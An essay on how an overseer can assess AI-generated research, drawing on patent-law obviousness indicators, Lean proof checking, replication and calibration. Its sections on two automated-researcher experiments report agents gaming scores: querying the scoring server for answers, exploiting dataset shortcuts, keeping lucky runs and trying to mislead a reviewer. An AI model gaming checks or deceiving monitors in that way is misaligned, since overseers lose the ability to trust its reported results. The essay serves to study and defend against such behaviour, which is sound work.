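The Supreme Court hoped the indicators would protect judges and juries from hindsight. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, ran the first experiments on how strong hindsight is in patent cases. He gave law students about a page of information on an existing technology and a problem to solve, based on one of two real lawsuits. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual instruction, and the patented solution was a ball marked with finger positions. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, which the inventor did by adding salt to the plastic.

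One group of students judged whether a solution would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill without knowing what it was or whether anyone had found one. A second group read the same page with a short description of the solution. For the baseball, 24% of the first group and 76% of the second said a solution would be obvious, and for the lure, 23% and 59% did.

If we simplify by treating the percentages as the probabilities a single juror would assign, learning the solution multiplies her odds that the invention is obvious by 10 for the baseball and by almost 5 for the lure. An indicator would need an equally large likelihood ratio in the other direction just to cancel the effect of hindsight.

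Mandel found that explicit warnings about hindsight, modelled on real jury instructions, did not help. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), 271 Patent Blog's summary of the study, reports that people who knew the solution and called it obvious were also more confident than those who had judged without it. Mandel argues that secondary considerations, including commercial success, do not cure the bias either. One would expect this, because a juror who hears that the marked baseball sold well still knows about it, and sales figures do not help her imagine the problem without it. The figures may push her verdict in the opposite direction from the bias, but they would offset it by the right amount only by luck.

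Lunney and Johnson object that Mandel did not ask both groups the same question. Students who had not seen the solution had to judge whether any solution would be obvious, and so whether one existed, while those who had seen it judged whether that particular solution was obvious. The students also read only a page of background, far less than a jury hears at trial, so those who saw the solution may have relied on it because it was the only part they understood.

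These are fair criticisms, but Lunney and Johnson found a similar gap in their own experiment. They gave students the problem of designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush. Of the students who did not know the solution, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who did. A third group read four possible designs and learned that an inventor had patented one of them, but not which. In this group, 38% called the real solution obvious, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 48%.

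This might mean that hindsight loses its effect when people see the real answer among plausible alternatives. But the third group's percentages also fell steadily down the list, from 90% for the first design to 38% for the second, which was the real one. The order of the designs may have caused some of that fall. Lunney and Johnson say they cannot explain why the hindsight effect disappeared.

Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* reports further experiments in which the *Graham* framework did not solve the problem of hindsight bias. The only remedy Mandel knows of is to split the decision in two, so that people judge how hard the inventor's problem was before they learn the solution.

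### What judges do with the evidence

Merges complained in 1988 that the Federal Circuit had turned commercial success from a tiebreaker into "a virtual trump card". The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner found this odd because the indicator is meant to help judges without technical training, and the Federal Circuit has more technical expertise than any other federal court.

Until 2007 the Federal Circuit generally required a challenger to find some teaching, suggestion or motivation in the prior art that pointed towards the invention. In *KSR v. Teleflex* the Supreme Court rejected the rigid use of this test, which made it easier to prove a patent obvious. Scholars predicted that patent owners would depend more on secondary considerations. *Secondary Considerations in Nonobviousness Analysis* (Thomas, 2011) examined the Federal Circuit's decisions in the first few years after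 the ruling and found that such evidence had little success outside pharmaceutical cases. In cases about mechanical inventions, the judges more often than not dismissed it summarily as insufficient.

Nexus may explain part of the difference, because a drug patent often covers the active ingredient that patients pay for, while a patented mechanism is usually one part of a machine. Patent owners may rely on the indicators most when the technical case is already going badly, so Thomas's finding does not show that the indicators are unreliable.

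In *Cycles of Obviousness* (2019), Holte and Sichelman compared decisions from before and after *KSR* and found a substantial increase in findings of obviousness, stronger in the trial courts than in the Federal Circuit. Lunney and Johnson covered a longer period, examining why patent owners lost their cases. From the 1940s to 1982, obviousness was the reason in about 65% of losses. It accounted for less than 15% on average between 1984 and 2001, less than 5% in 2005, and just under 20% from 2008 to 2010. The quality of inventions is unlikely to have varied this widely, so much of the change must have come from the courts. A favourable verdict therefore did not mean the same thing in 2005 as in 1975.

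Simple success rates are harder still to interpret. *Nonobviousness and the Federal Circuit* (Cotropia, 2007) examined four years of infringement appeals before *KSR*. The judges held 36% of patents nonobvious and 28% obvious, and set aside the lower court's decision on the rest. Cotropia warns that these figures are weak evidence of how strict the standard was, because litigants adapt to it.

Lunney and Johnson illustrate the problem with three imaginary patents whose chances of being upheld are 50%, 35% and 20%. If parties go to court only when the chance is about 35%, and otherwise settle, only the second case reaches a judgment. If the court then becomes more lenient and every patent's chance rises by 15 percentage points, the third patent's chance becomes 35%, so that case goes to court and the other two settle. The court still upholds 35% of the patents it sees, and anyone watching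 the success rate would conclude that nothing had changed. An overseer faces the same difficulty if an AI developer submits only work it expects to be borderline, or only work it expects to pass.

### The missing answer key

None of these studies can show how often the indicators lead to the right verdict. Mandel argues in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the standard is undefined, because the Supreme Court had never said in its eight decisions on nonobviousness how large a step an inventor must take. He adds that laypeople cannot judge accurately from the standpoint of someone with more training.

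Lunney and Johnson criticize Mandel's experiments for lacking a known correct answer. Bias is a departure from the true value, and a difference between two groups does not show which is closer to it. In the lawsuits over the baseball and the lure, two judges had considered each patent obvious and two had not. If both cases were that close, the students who knew the solution may have been nearer the truth. But Lunney and Johnson concede that the rulings cannot serve as the true answer, because the rulings already reflect the courts' views about hindsight.

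Defenders of the indicators mostly argue that courts would do worse without them. Judge Randall Rader compared ruling on obviousness to walking a tightrope blindfolded, with objective evidence as the safety net. A 1964 article that the Supreme Court cited in *Graham* argued that such evidence makes courts less dependent on partisan experts. Thomas wants courts to use this evidence more because it gives them accessible information about how the invention came about. Liu thinks economic indicators such as sales and licences do not fit a statute based on what a technical person would have found obvious, but are informative enough that the law should change to accommodate them.

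The defenders have a point, and Mandel's results do not refute it. Evidence can improve verdicts on average even if the people weighing it remain biased, and Mandel did not show that jurors decide worse with the indicators than without them. But evidence that is easy for a judge to understand is not necessarily accurate.

Another defence of commercial success does not depend on its accuracy. In 1977 Kitch, who had earlier broken the argument from sales into four doubtful steps, proposed that patents work like mining claims, which encourage people to invest in developing a site. On this theory, commercial success is a reason to uphold a patent because companies have made valuable contracts in reliance on it. Whatever its merits in patent law, this reason cannot help someone decide whether an AI system's result is true, and an overseer has more reason to worry about a false result if many people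 have already built on it.

### When ordinary practitioners have AI

AI is also changing the hypothetical person patent law uses to judge whether an invention is obvious. In *Everything Is Obvious*, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued that once inventive machines become standard research tools, the person of ordinary skill should be someone who uses one, or the machine itself. As the machines improve, fewer inventions would pass the test.

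Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, explains why the change could be drastic. To prove an invention obvious, a challenger typically shows that its elements appear in several earlier sources, that a skilled person would have had a motive to combine them, and that this person could reasonably have expected the combination to work. Generative AI makes all three easier to show, because it can search distant fields, explain why someone might combine what it finds there, and predict the outcome. Perritt writes that if AI can invent everything and every practitioner has AI, it could become impossible to patent anything.

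Perritt thinks that patents can survive because AI can imitate the methodical experiments of Thomas Edison's teams but not the sudden insights of Nikola Tesla. Inventions that come from such insights would remain nonobvious even if a computer replaced the person of ordinary skill.

This answer is unconvincing. Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 160 years, so a limit on what AI can discover is a poor foundation for a legal test. If the proof came from methodical search, such search can reach results that people would have credited to insight. Under the statute, how an invention was made also does not count against a patent. A flash of insight could still be evidence that the result was unpredictable, but the main witness to it would be the inventor, who has money at stake. Perritt himself advises patent lawyers to identify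 and claim the parts of an invention that came from inspiration, which would give every applicant a reason to report inspiration whether or not it occurred.

In a 2008 article, Mandel proposes a more promising standard, based on how probable the invention would have been for a person of ordinary skill working on the problem. That probability is guesswork for a human inventor, but with AI, researchers could produce something closer to an answer key than anything patent law has now. They could give the problem many times to a model whose training data ended before the filing date and count how often it finds the solution.

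This approach would not work for every invention. Mandel notes that the hard part of Post-it notes was thinking of them, whereas the hard part of an HIV vaccine is making one. For an invention like the Post-it note, stating the problem would give away most of the answer. The model would also have to resemble the tools practitioners used on that date.

The same reasoning limits what an overseer can learn from earlier failures. When mathematicians without AI have failed to solve a problem, their failure is good evidence that the problem was hard for them, but much weaker evidence that it is hard for a system that can try thousands of approaches.

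### Using the indicators on AI work

The patent indicators are evidence of whether an invention was inventive. An overseer has little need to know this, since an obvious safety measure that works is as good as an ingenious one. Some indicators also have the opposite meaning when used to judge whether work is correct. Unexpected results help a patent owner, but they should make an overseer suspicious because they may come from a shortcut like those that Anthropic disqualified. Near-simultaneous invention, which counts against a patent, is evidence that a finding is correct if the second team worked independently.

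Sales and copying are some evidence of whether a product works, but only where its users would notice a failure. Customers soon discover that a bottle leaks. But a flaw in an argument that an AI system is safe may stay hidden until the system encounters a situation the argument got wrong, and by then the argument's popularity will have reassured many people.

This kind of evidence also takes years to accumulate. The court in the Cipro case looked back over 21 years, and the sewing-machine company needed a long period of production to reach nine million machines. Someone who must decide this month whether to use a training method produced by an AI system has no such record. If she waits for one, other researchers may build on the method in the meantime, and the developer may replace the system that produced it.

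The largest difference between patents and AI is optimisation pressure. A patent owner can advertise, choose which licences to show the court and hire a persuasive expert, but no inventor has tried thousands of arguments on the judge and kept the ones that won. An AI developer can do the equivalent by training a system on its reviewers' verdicts, even without meaning to deceive anyone. The failures of the patent indicators arose under much weaker pressure, so an overseer should expect the same indicators to perform worse once developers train on them.

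Patent courts also hear from an opponent. Blair-Stanek observes that an accused infringer has more incentive and more resources to find proof of invalidity than the patent office had when it granted the patent. In roughly half of infringement suits, the court invalidates some or all of the patent, although technically trained examiners had approved it. Disputed patents are not a representative sample, but the figure suggests how much expert review can miss when nobody is paid to prove it wrong. An overseer who has only the developer's evidence is like a court that hears only from the patent owner.

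Mandel's experiments suggest an easy precaution. Before reading an AI system's solution, specialists can write down how they would approach the problem, what answer they expect and how hard they think it is. Once they have read the solution, it will influence their answers to these questions, and warning them about hindsight will probably not help. The experiments tested judgements of obviousness, so they do not prove that hindsight distorts judgements of correctness to the same degree, but a fluent solution could easily make a reader feel that she would have reached it herself.

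The failure of others carries over to AI better than the other indicators because it is *ex ante* evidence in Karshtedt's sense, which the developer cannot influence. But it is useful only if people could tell when an attempt had failed, as in the insecticide trade, where everyone knew that the sprayers leaked. A method for making AI systems honest might fail without anyone noticing, and the record would then make the problem look easier than it is.

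Even a clear history of failure shows only that a problem is hard, and hard problems attract wrong solutions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of the solutions submitted for a routine problem are right, but only 1 in 100 of those for a famous problem. Suppose also that a check passes 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A solution that passes has a 95% chance of being right if it is for the routine problem, but only a 16% chance if it is for the famous one. To be 95% sure of a solution to the famous problem, the overseer would need a check with a likelihood ratio of almost 1,900. If it still passed 95% of right solutions, it could pass only about one wrong solution in 2,000.

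## Testing results without following the reasoning

Some checks let through hardly any wrong solutions, but each works only for certain kinds of claim. The overseer's first step is therefore to find the parts of a claim that she can test no matter how the AI system reached it. Suppose a system reports that a new training method makes a chatbot more honest. She can test whether the chatbot now makes fewer false statements on a fixed set of questions. The test does not show whether the chatbot will be honest with customers or whether the method caused the improvement.

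### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented this factorisation:

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 2^67 − 1 was not prime, but nobody before Cole had found its factors. Anyone could confirm his answer by multiplying the factors together, without knowing how he had found them or whether he was a good mathematician. A wrong answer could pass only if the person checking it made an arithmetic mistake.

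The multiplication doesn't measure how good Cole's method was, and the method might have been far too slow for larger numbers. It also matters who chose the number, because anyone can multiply two large primes and then pretend to have factored the product. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI system can factor large numbers should pick the numbers herself.

Many claims about AI safety have no such short demonstration. For example, no single answer could prove that a model never deceives its users, although a single lie would disprove it.

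### What a proof checker certifies

For most theorems, the nearest equivalent to Cole's multiplication is a formal proof. Hales (2026) describes this in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as a proof checked exhaustively, almost always by computer, at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems began writing them on a large scale. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long and took 11 days to generate.

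In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, and the check is the same whoever wrote the proof. But "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, gives four questions to ask about AI-generated code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
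3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three, but the first usually needs a person who knows both Lean and the subject. Buzzard's example is a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the formal statement is false. Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement, although no valid proof of it could exist.

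### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 175,187 Lean files. Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all of them compiled on the day of release. Code can compile and still assume what it is supposed to prove, so Sutherland also listed the assumptions behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms. His copy of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, matched the official one byte for byte, so no one had altered a definition in it to make the theorem easier.

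Dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

The remaining worry was that a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers recommend running several separately written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Several accepted Alpöge's proof, including Breitner's own con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

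That left people with the question of whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \text{ and }\ s\neq 1,\quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

where $\zeta$ is Riemann's zeta function. The statement excludes the negative even numbers because they are known zeros that the hypothesis does not concern. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The function has no value there, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

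A number theorist can check that line in a minute, provided she trusts Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$. She has good reason to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that formalised the theory of the zeta function and related functions, used it to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, and wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Faulty definitions would probably have caused problems in that work. The statement was also public more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to what Claude could prove.

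These checks make it hard to see how the theorem could be false, but they do little to help anyone understand the argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own successful checks and then used three AI systems to help write a readable guide. Its second draft, dated two days after the proof's release, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On 25 November, a shortened Lean proof appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so the length of an AI's proof is evidently a poor guide to how much argument the theorem needs.

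Checking a proof also doesn't establish how important the result is or who deserves credit for it. The Riemann hypothesis matters because of what mathematicians can do with it, and they had worked out those uses long before anyone proved it. To assign credit, someone has to trace where the ideas came from. Rubinstein has begun this with a census of the published results that the Lean proof uses.

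On the day Alpöge released his proof, Alessandro Masullo posted a 940-page draft proof that was easier to read but much less secure. Masullo wrote it without AI, and a specialist had been reading it for months (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. An overseer who had to rely on one of the two proofs that evening would have done better to choose Alpöge's, even though nobody understood it.

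### When the statement is harder to check than the proof

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because a short, vetted statement of it already existed. For the Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI supplied its own formal theorem, which the expert committee at first found too weak.

Weak statements are easy to miss. Buzzard cites the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem for which the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is partly reasonable, since a mistake in the definitions could easily have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a mistake that makes a theorem weaker also makes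 it easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

The danger is greater if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. A developer who rewards the system for every verified theorem will also unintentionally reward statements that are slightly too weak. An overseer can avoid this by fixing the statement before the system starts work, as Mathlib's contributors had done for the Riemann hypothesis. If that is impossible, she can ask experts for further tests that a genuine solution should pass, as the committee did.

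Sometimes the formal proof concerns a different result from the one in the paper. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra dating from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but readers could easily assume it did. They can find out only by comparing the theorem stated in the code with the one in the paper.

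Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written argument may differ from the formal proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument, which people will study and build on, is correct.

Douglas and colleagues concluded from their Yang–Mills review that groups like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period so they can release it with an account of what it does and does not establish. That account is more useful to an overseer than being told only that a proof has passed. Douglas and colleagues also said the physics community should set the policy, not the group that applies it.

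### Replication and advance prediction

For most research results, which are not theorems, the usual test is to run the experiment again. Replication guards against invented data, simple errors and luck. Luck is a particular problem with AI systems because they can repeat an experiment many times and report the best run. Suppose a method's true score is 50 and individual runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of ten runs will, on average, score between 54 and 55. New runs by someone else will average about 50, showing that the reported score was too high.

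An exact replication also repeats any flaw in the original test. If a model can guess the right answers from a quirk of the dataset, it will do so in every test that uses that dataset. To find such a flaw, the second team has to change something, such as the data or the model. A failure is then harder to interpret, because the original result may have been genuine but hold only in its original setting.

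Predicting results in advance guards against fitting an explanation to results that are already known. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if it would have been unlikely to succeed were the theory wrong. Suppose a correct theory's predictions come true 90% of the time. If a prediction would also come true half the time under a wrong theory ("the score will go up"), its success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If it would come true 5% of the time under a wrong theory ("the score will rise by 12 to 14 points"), the ratio is 18.

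The overseer also has to know how many predictions the system made. If a system with no insight registers 20 independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A public register guards against this only if it also keeps the failed predictions.

### Scores and the April experiment

Where there is no theorem to check, an AI system's developers often reduce success to a number. In the weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, that number was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

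$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80% (invented figures), the strong model would score 64.6% at the human researchers' PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at the agents' PGR of 0.97.

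In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 0.5 billion. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' working environment. The agents could send their predictions as often as they liked to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

The two humans had tuned four published methods. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, far longer than the humans, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison shows that a developer can buy a large improvement on this measure quite cheaply, but because the agents had so much more time, it does not show that they had better ideas.

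The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents had unlimited access to the server and could keep adjusting their methods to the same test questions. Results on new tasks are more informative. The best method's PGRs of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding suggest that much of the gain was real. Anthropic reports that the second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. That method relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and the model could do much less in coding.

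The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence against the 0.97 result than it seems. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used a technique that had a PGR of 0.78 in the chat experiment. They suspect the trial failed because the method uses Sonnet's own judgements, which they did not draw out well enough.

### How the agents gamed the score

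Besides the two disqualified entries described earlier, one of which picked the most common answer while the other ran the code against tests, the agents found another way to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had anticipated cheating and tried to remove patterns that might give away the answers. For the coding task, they collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. This precaution created a new shortcut. One agent learned to sort the programs by the model that had written them, and then worked out which groups were more often correct.

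Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could find the right one by submitting its predictions, changing one answer and resubmitting them to see whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of, which would have made little difference to the total. An agent that did it for every question would have scored perfectly without training a model.

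Others exploited luck. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times from different random starting points, kept the version with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The failure of the reserve test was more surprising. Wen and colleagues had set aside questions that were harder or came from different sources, a common way to detect shortcuts. In mathematics and coding, methods that relied on shortcuts did well on those questions too, presumably because the easy and hard questions shared the same patterns.

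People therefore could not detect these entries from the scores, but they could by inspecting the agents' work. A program that runs unit tests has not learned from a teacher, and a series of submissions that differ by one answer is hard to explain innocently. Anthropic recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Inspecting methods in this way is easier than following a proof, because the inspector only has to see where the answers came from. It may become harder, since Wen and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for outcomes to eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify.

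### A better-guarded test

The August 2026 experiment had much stronger protections. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of five Claude agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the resulting models on three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour.

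On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0 overall, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. Each behaviour also had one further benchmark that the agents did not know about. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the paper before any results came in. Other AI systems compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

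The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Because Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, they ran a separate test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in simulated conversations. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger.

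This is much better evidence than the April score, because the improvements held up on tests that the agents had not optimised for. The evidence on side effects is weaker. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction-following had only 200 questions and could miss a drop of around 11 points. All ten winning methods passed, although scores on that test fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If the methods had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, since they share questions and some of the models, but the pattern suggests that the methods did make models worse at following instructions.

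The comparison with humans also needs care. The researchers collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours, from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, by 20% on deception, according to Anthropic. But the humans could not see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores inflates the result, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

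After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and a second review confirmed the suspicious cases. Together they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

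Those 39 are only the cases the monitor caught. Several agents revealed what they were doing by writing it down, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that tried harder might leave no such record.

### Was the claimed method responsible?

An overseer who relies on a measured result needs to establish that the score came from the claimed method, just as a patent owner who cites sales needs to establish that they came from the claimed invention. In April, the claim was that a strong model had learned from a weak teacher. An agent got its score by running the programs to see whether they worked, so the score was genuine but did not support that claim.

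The overseer could catch many such cases with a simple control: replace the teacher's answers with random ones and run the method again. If the strong model does just as well, it was not learning from the teacher, and the method's success needs a different explanation. This would expose the agents that chose the most common answer, ran the code or extracted answers from the server, even if the overseer had never thought of those tricks. A method exposed this way could still be worthwhile, because some legitimate methods draw mainly on what the strong model already knows. To catch results that came from lucky random starting points, the overseer would need another control, a fresh run on new questions.

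In the August experiment, the ban on copying stronger models served a similar purpose. Without it, an agent could have improved a small model by training it on Claude's well-behaved answers. The score would have been real, but it would have shown only that the agent had a better-behaved model to imitate. No such model will be available when the most advanced model is the one that needs correcting.

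Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to that situation. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. In the main experiment, Petri scores were evidence because nobody had selected methods for doing well on the audit. This time the agent was optimising for the Petri score, so part of the 65% may come from learning what the audit rewards. To find out, the researchers would need a different audit that had played no part in the search.

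Researchers already knew how to measure all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built one. An overseer given a proposed remedy for such a failure has no score to check, and may have to look at how well the same system has done on problems whose answers she knows.

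## Track record on questions with known answers

A record of past answers helps an overseer only if it lets her predict how the AI system will do on work she cannot grade. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that the point of evaluation in general is prediction. Universities, for example, look at applicants' test scores because they expect the scores to predict how well applicants will do in their studies. A test that predicts well in one setting can be useless in another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test that works well for humans, partly because it cannot read.

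### Choosing the questions

The test questions must have answers that the overseer knows but that the system has not been given. If a problem's solution was in the training data, the system may recall it instead of working it out. The questions must also resemble the work that the overseer cannot check. If she wants to know whether to trust the system's reading of an ambiguous experiment, its record in arithmetic won't help her much. She would learn more by giving it ambiguous experiments from the past whose meaning later became clear.

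Questions with known answers can come from work that an expert can grade but the overseer cannot. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between the overseer's and the expert's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and Samuel Bowman in 2022.

Suppose a lawyer with no medical training must accept or reject an AI system's treatment advice in 200 old cases. The advice is good in 100 cases and bad in the other 100, and only a panel of doctors knows which is which. If the lawyer accepts 90 of the good recommendations and 30 of the bad ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. The tester can then give her a second AI system that criticises the advice and see whether the ratio rises. This setup, called sandwiching, tests the overseer and her methods as well as the system, which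 is why Bowkis and colleagues recommend it for trying out new forms of scalable oversight.

Testing a system on questions with known answers works only as long as some expert is better than the system. The experts may also be wrong. For example, a panel of physicists in 1880 would have marked down a system for correctly denying that the aether exists.

Bowkis and colleagues' other source is research that people completed after the system's training data ended. The tester gives the system what was known at the time, asks what the researchers would find or which lead they should follow, and compares its answers with what happened. She can also give it the notes, drafts and code of a half-finished project and measure how well it continues the work compared with people. This tests the fuzzy judgements that matter in research, some of which nobody could have graded at the time. Older models' training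 data ended earlier, so more finished research is available for testing them.

When a tester asks an AI system to predict the results of finished experiments, the system must not be able to look them up. Drafts or talks may also have leaked the results into its training data before publication. The tester also needs to compare the system with a simple rule. Suppose 80% of published experiments confirmed their hypothesis. A system that always predicted success would then be right 80% of the time without understanding any of the experiments. Finished projects are also mostly on problems that people managed to solve, which may be easier than the one the overseer now faces.

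### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

An overseer who knows only a system's overall accuracy cannot tell which of its answers to accept. To make that possible, the system has to attach a probability to each answer, and a tester has to check those probabilities. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

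Suppose three systems answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 810 right.

| System | Confidence it states | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on 600 answers, 60% on 400 | 570 of the 600, 240 of the 400 | 0.12 |
| B | 81% on every answer | 810 of 1,000 | 0.15 |
| C | 95% on every answer | 810 of 1,000 | 0.17 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability, so exaggerating its confidence makes its expected score worse.

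System C is overconfident, since 19% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are wrong. System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an overseer separate its good answers from its bad ones. With system A, she can accept the 600 confident answers, 5% of which are wrong, and look for other evidence on the rest.

Even A's record may mislead the overseer. Suppose A answered 600 questions with 95% confidence, and got 490 of the 500 easy ones and 80 of the 100 hard ones right. Its overall accuracy was 570 out of 600, or 95%, which matches its stated confidence, but its accuracy on the hard questions was only 80%. If the work that the overseer cannot check is also hard, 80% is the better guide, and even that may be too high if the work is harder than anything in the record.

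### How performance changes with difficulty

An average score depends on how many easy questions the tester included. Burden gives the example of a system that solves mazes. An 80% success rate means little if the mazes could all have been trivial, so he would rather report something like the largest maze the system can reliably solve. That figure should stay the same if the tester changes the mix of mazes.

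Educational testers have a standard method for separating ability from difficulty, called item response theory. In its simplest version, the probability that test-taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the test-taker's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A system has an 88% chance on a question 2 units below its ability, a 50% chance on one that matches it and a 12% chance on one 2 units above. If the overseer knew where her uncheckable task belonged on this scale, she could forecast the system's chance of success.

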